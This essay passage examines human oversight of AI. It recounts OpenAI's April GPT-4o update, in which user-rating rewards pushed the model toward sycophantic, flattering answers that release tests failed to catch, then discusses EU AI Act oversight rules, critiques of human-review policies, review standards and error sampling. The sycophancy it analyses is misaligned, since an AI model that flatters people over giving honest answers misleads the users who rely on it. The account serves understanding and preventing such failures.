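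OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Let w be the weight of the users' ratings:

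reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user rating

Suppose Ruth asks whether her appeal letter is ready to send. An honest answer, that the letter is too long, has a primary score of 8 and an average user rating of 5. A flattering answer has a primary score of 6 and a rating of 9.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

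At the higher weight, training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. The users' ratings may be sincere, since people often can't tell when they rate an answer whether it will serve them well. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a preference for agreeable answers could influence both the training and the test that should have caught its effects. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process.

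The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it describes several changes that may have acted together, including changes to memory. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings or address whether people who see ChatGPT as a companion rate it differently from people who see it as a tool. But it shows that ordinary users can influence a model without knowing it, and that a developer can't rely on them to notice when the influence is harmful.

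### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They concern people who oversee a system in use, and the strictest apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in employment, education or access to essential services. If Ruth worked in the EU, the strictest rules could well cover an assistant that ranks job applicants for her food bank, but would not normally cover one that drafts a donor report.

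Article 14 is mainly about design. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to act.

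Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left their wording unchanged but delayed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

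The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain products where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to all AI systems, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reason is that the stricter duty burdened smaller organisations in particular.

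Ruth's food bank could probably meet the new duty with a short course suited to its staff and the way they use AI. The course would probably be more likely to help if it let staff practise spotting a specific warning sign, as the lessons that had some success did. The new wording gives an organisation no reason to find out whether its course worked.

### Can people do the oversight that rules assign them?

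Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the rules then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person is watching it, and that when it causes harm, the agency and the company that supplied it can blame that person. Working conditions add to the problem, as Green says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

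Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could start using it.

Later experiments support the claim about ability. The testers who approved 86 percent of dangerous commands were professionals, and the managers who reviewed budgets and job descriptions missed more than half of the errors however the author was labeled. Both groups had a simpler task than judging whether a risk score is fair, though neither was overseeing a government algorithm.

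One reply is that Green's criticism applies less to Article 14 than to rules that merely require a person to be involved. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people who must take part in every decision from people who monitor a system and can intervene. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation might try to comply by having someone click through each decision. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which may protect the public better. In draft guidelines, the Commission similarly says that involving people who can't actually overturn an output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

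This reply works only if someone defines "effectively" and measures it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that a threshold is hard to set when nobody can say what counts as safe enough.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) go further in answering Green. They agree that oversight can easily fail and that bad oversight creates an illusion of control, but they propose dividing oversight among several people instead of relying on one person at the screen. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct a single AI-generated report, a developer might look for patterns of error across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

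That standard can be tested by comparing how much harm occurs with and without the overseer. But Gaube and colleagues offer a framework, and have not yet shown in a trial that several layers catch what one person misses. Like Green, they want organisations to take responsibility for more than the user's final approval, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. They differ mainly on timing. Green wants evidence that people can do the job before an agency adopts the system, while a layered organisation could also discover after adoption that they can't. For decisions about someone's benefits or liberty, requiring evidence first seems safer. For a donor report, which Ruth can check against her own records, it would be excessive.

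### Remedies within an organisation

An organisation can begin by making one named person accountable for each document or agent. In some organisations that labelled the AI an "employee", managers reported that accountability shifted to the AI. Naming a person might counter that shift, although nobody has tested this in such organisations. The person needs the time, information and authority to reject the work. Otherwise, as Green objects, they will only take the blame for errors they couldn't have prevented.

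*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers need lasting motivation as well as understanding and control, and that organisations should therefore design oversight as a job. A job that consists of reading hundreds of nearly identical outputs is badly designed, even if the overseer has full authority.

A minimum review standard should specify which items to compare with which records. "Review the report carefully" is too vague to follow or verify. For the donor report, the standard could require comparing every total with the ledger, every named donor with the payment records, and every date with the notes. These checks would have found three of the four faults in the first draft. The fourth, the appeal on the last page, is a matter of judgement, so somebody also has to read the report as a donor would.

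Anthropic advises regulators against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from this advice, but the experiment with the dangerous commands supports it. A better standard would limit how many decisions a person has to make in one sitting.

When there is too much to check, an organisation can check a random sample thoroughly. If a share e of the items contain an error and the checker recognises a share r of the errors, the chance that a sample of n items reveals at least one is about

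1 − (1 − e × r)^n

Suppose an assistant writes 500 thank-you letters and Ruth compares 50 of them with the payment records, recognising 90 percent of the errors she meets. If 10 percent of the letters state the wrong amount, she is about 99 percent likely to find at least one error. If only 2 percent do, the chance is about 60 percent. Sampling therefore reveals common faults more reliably than rare ones. It also leaves any errors in the other 450 letters uncorrected, so if Ruth finds an error, she should look for its cause and check the letters it could have affected.

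Escalation helps only if it adds a check. When managers pass a document on to avoid responsibility for it, the second reviewer may assume that the first has already read it closely. An organisation could require the first reviewer to write down what they checked and what they couldn't settle. "I compared the totals with the ledger, but I can't tell whether this grant counts as a donation" is more useful than "Please take a look" because it shows the second reviewer what still needs checking. Ruth may have no colleague to ask, but a treasurer or trustee could check a few letters each month.

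### When errors become rarer and harder to see

Better models should leave fewer errors for people to catch, but those that remain may be harder to notice. Suppose an older assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 factual claims, and Ruth catches 40 percent of them. A newer one makes 10 errors in the same number of claims, but its errors are so plausible that she catches only 10 percent.

| In 1,000 claims | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
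|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Newer assistant | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Ruth's donors receive far fewer errors even though her checking has become much less effective, so worse oversight can coincide with better results. The gain would disappear if she responded by giving the assistant ten times as much work, which would leave 90 errors, or if the remaining errors did more damage than the old ones.

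The number of errors caught would also give her a false picture, because it falls by a factor of 40 while the number made falls by a factor of 10. An organisation that judges an assistant by complaints and corrections will overestimate how much the assistant has improved, because complaints become rarer both when there are fewer errors and when people stop noticing them. A developer that relies on ratings has the same problem.

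Rare errors also make it harder for users to stay attentive and to learn from a system's mistakes. The players in the assembly-line game learned where the AI failed because its errors kept costing them money. Someone who finds one error in 1,000 claims has almost no chance to learn a pattern and little reason to expect the next claim to be wrong.

One way to keep reviewers in practice is to plant errors in some of the documents they check, and remove any they miss before the documents go out. The share they catch of each kind of error would show where checking still works. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the current model makes, or reviewers would get good at catching mistakes that no longer occur.

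Laypeople should also stop checking what they can't judge. If an agent writes a program for Ruth's donor list, she is unlikely to spot a security fault by reading the code, and asking her to approve it line by line would only make her responsible for it. Automatic tests or a specialist would be more likely to find one. Ruth's time is better spent checking facts that perhaps only she knows, such as that Hartwell Foods gave nothing.
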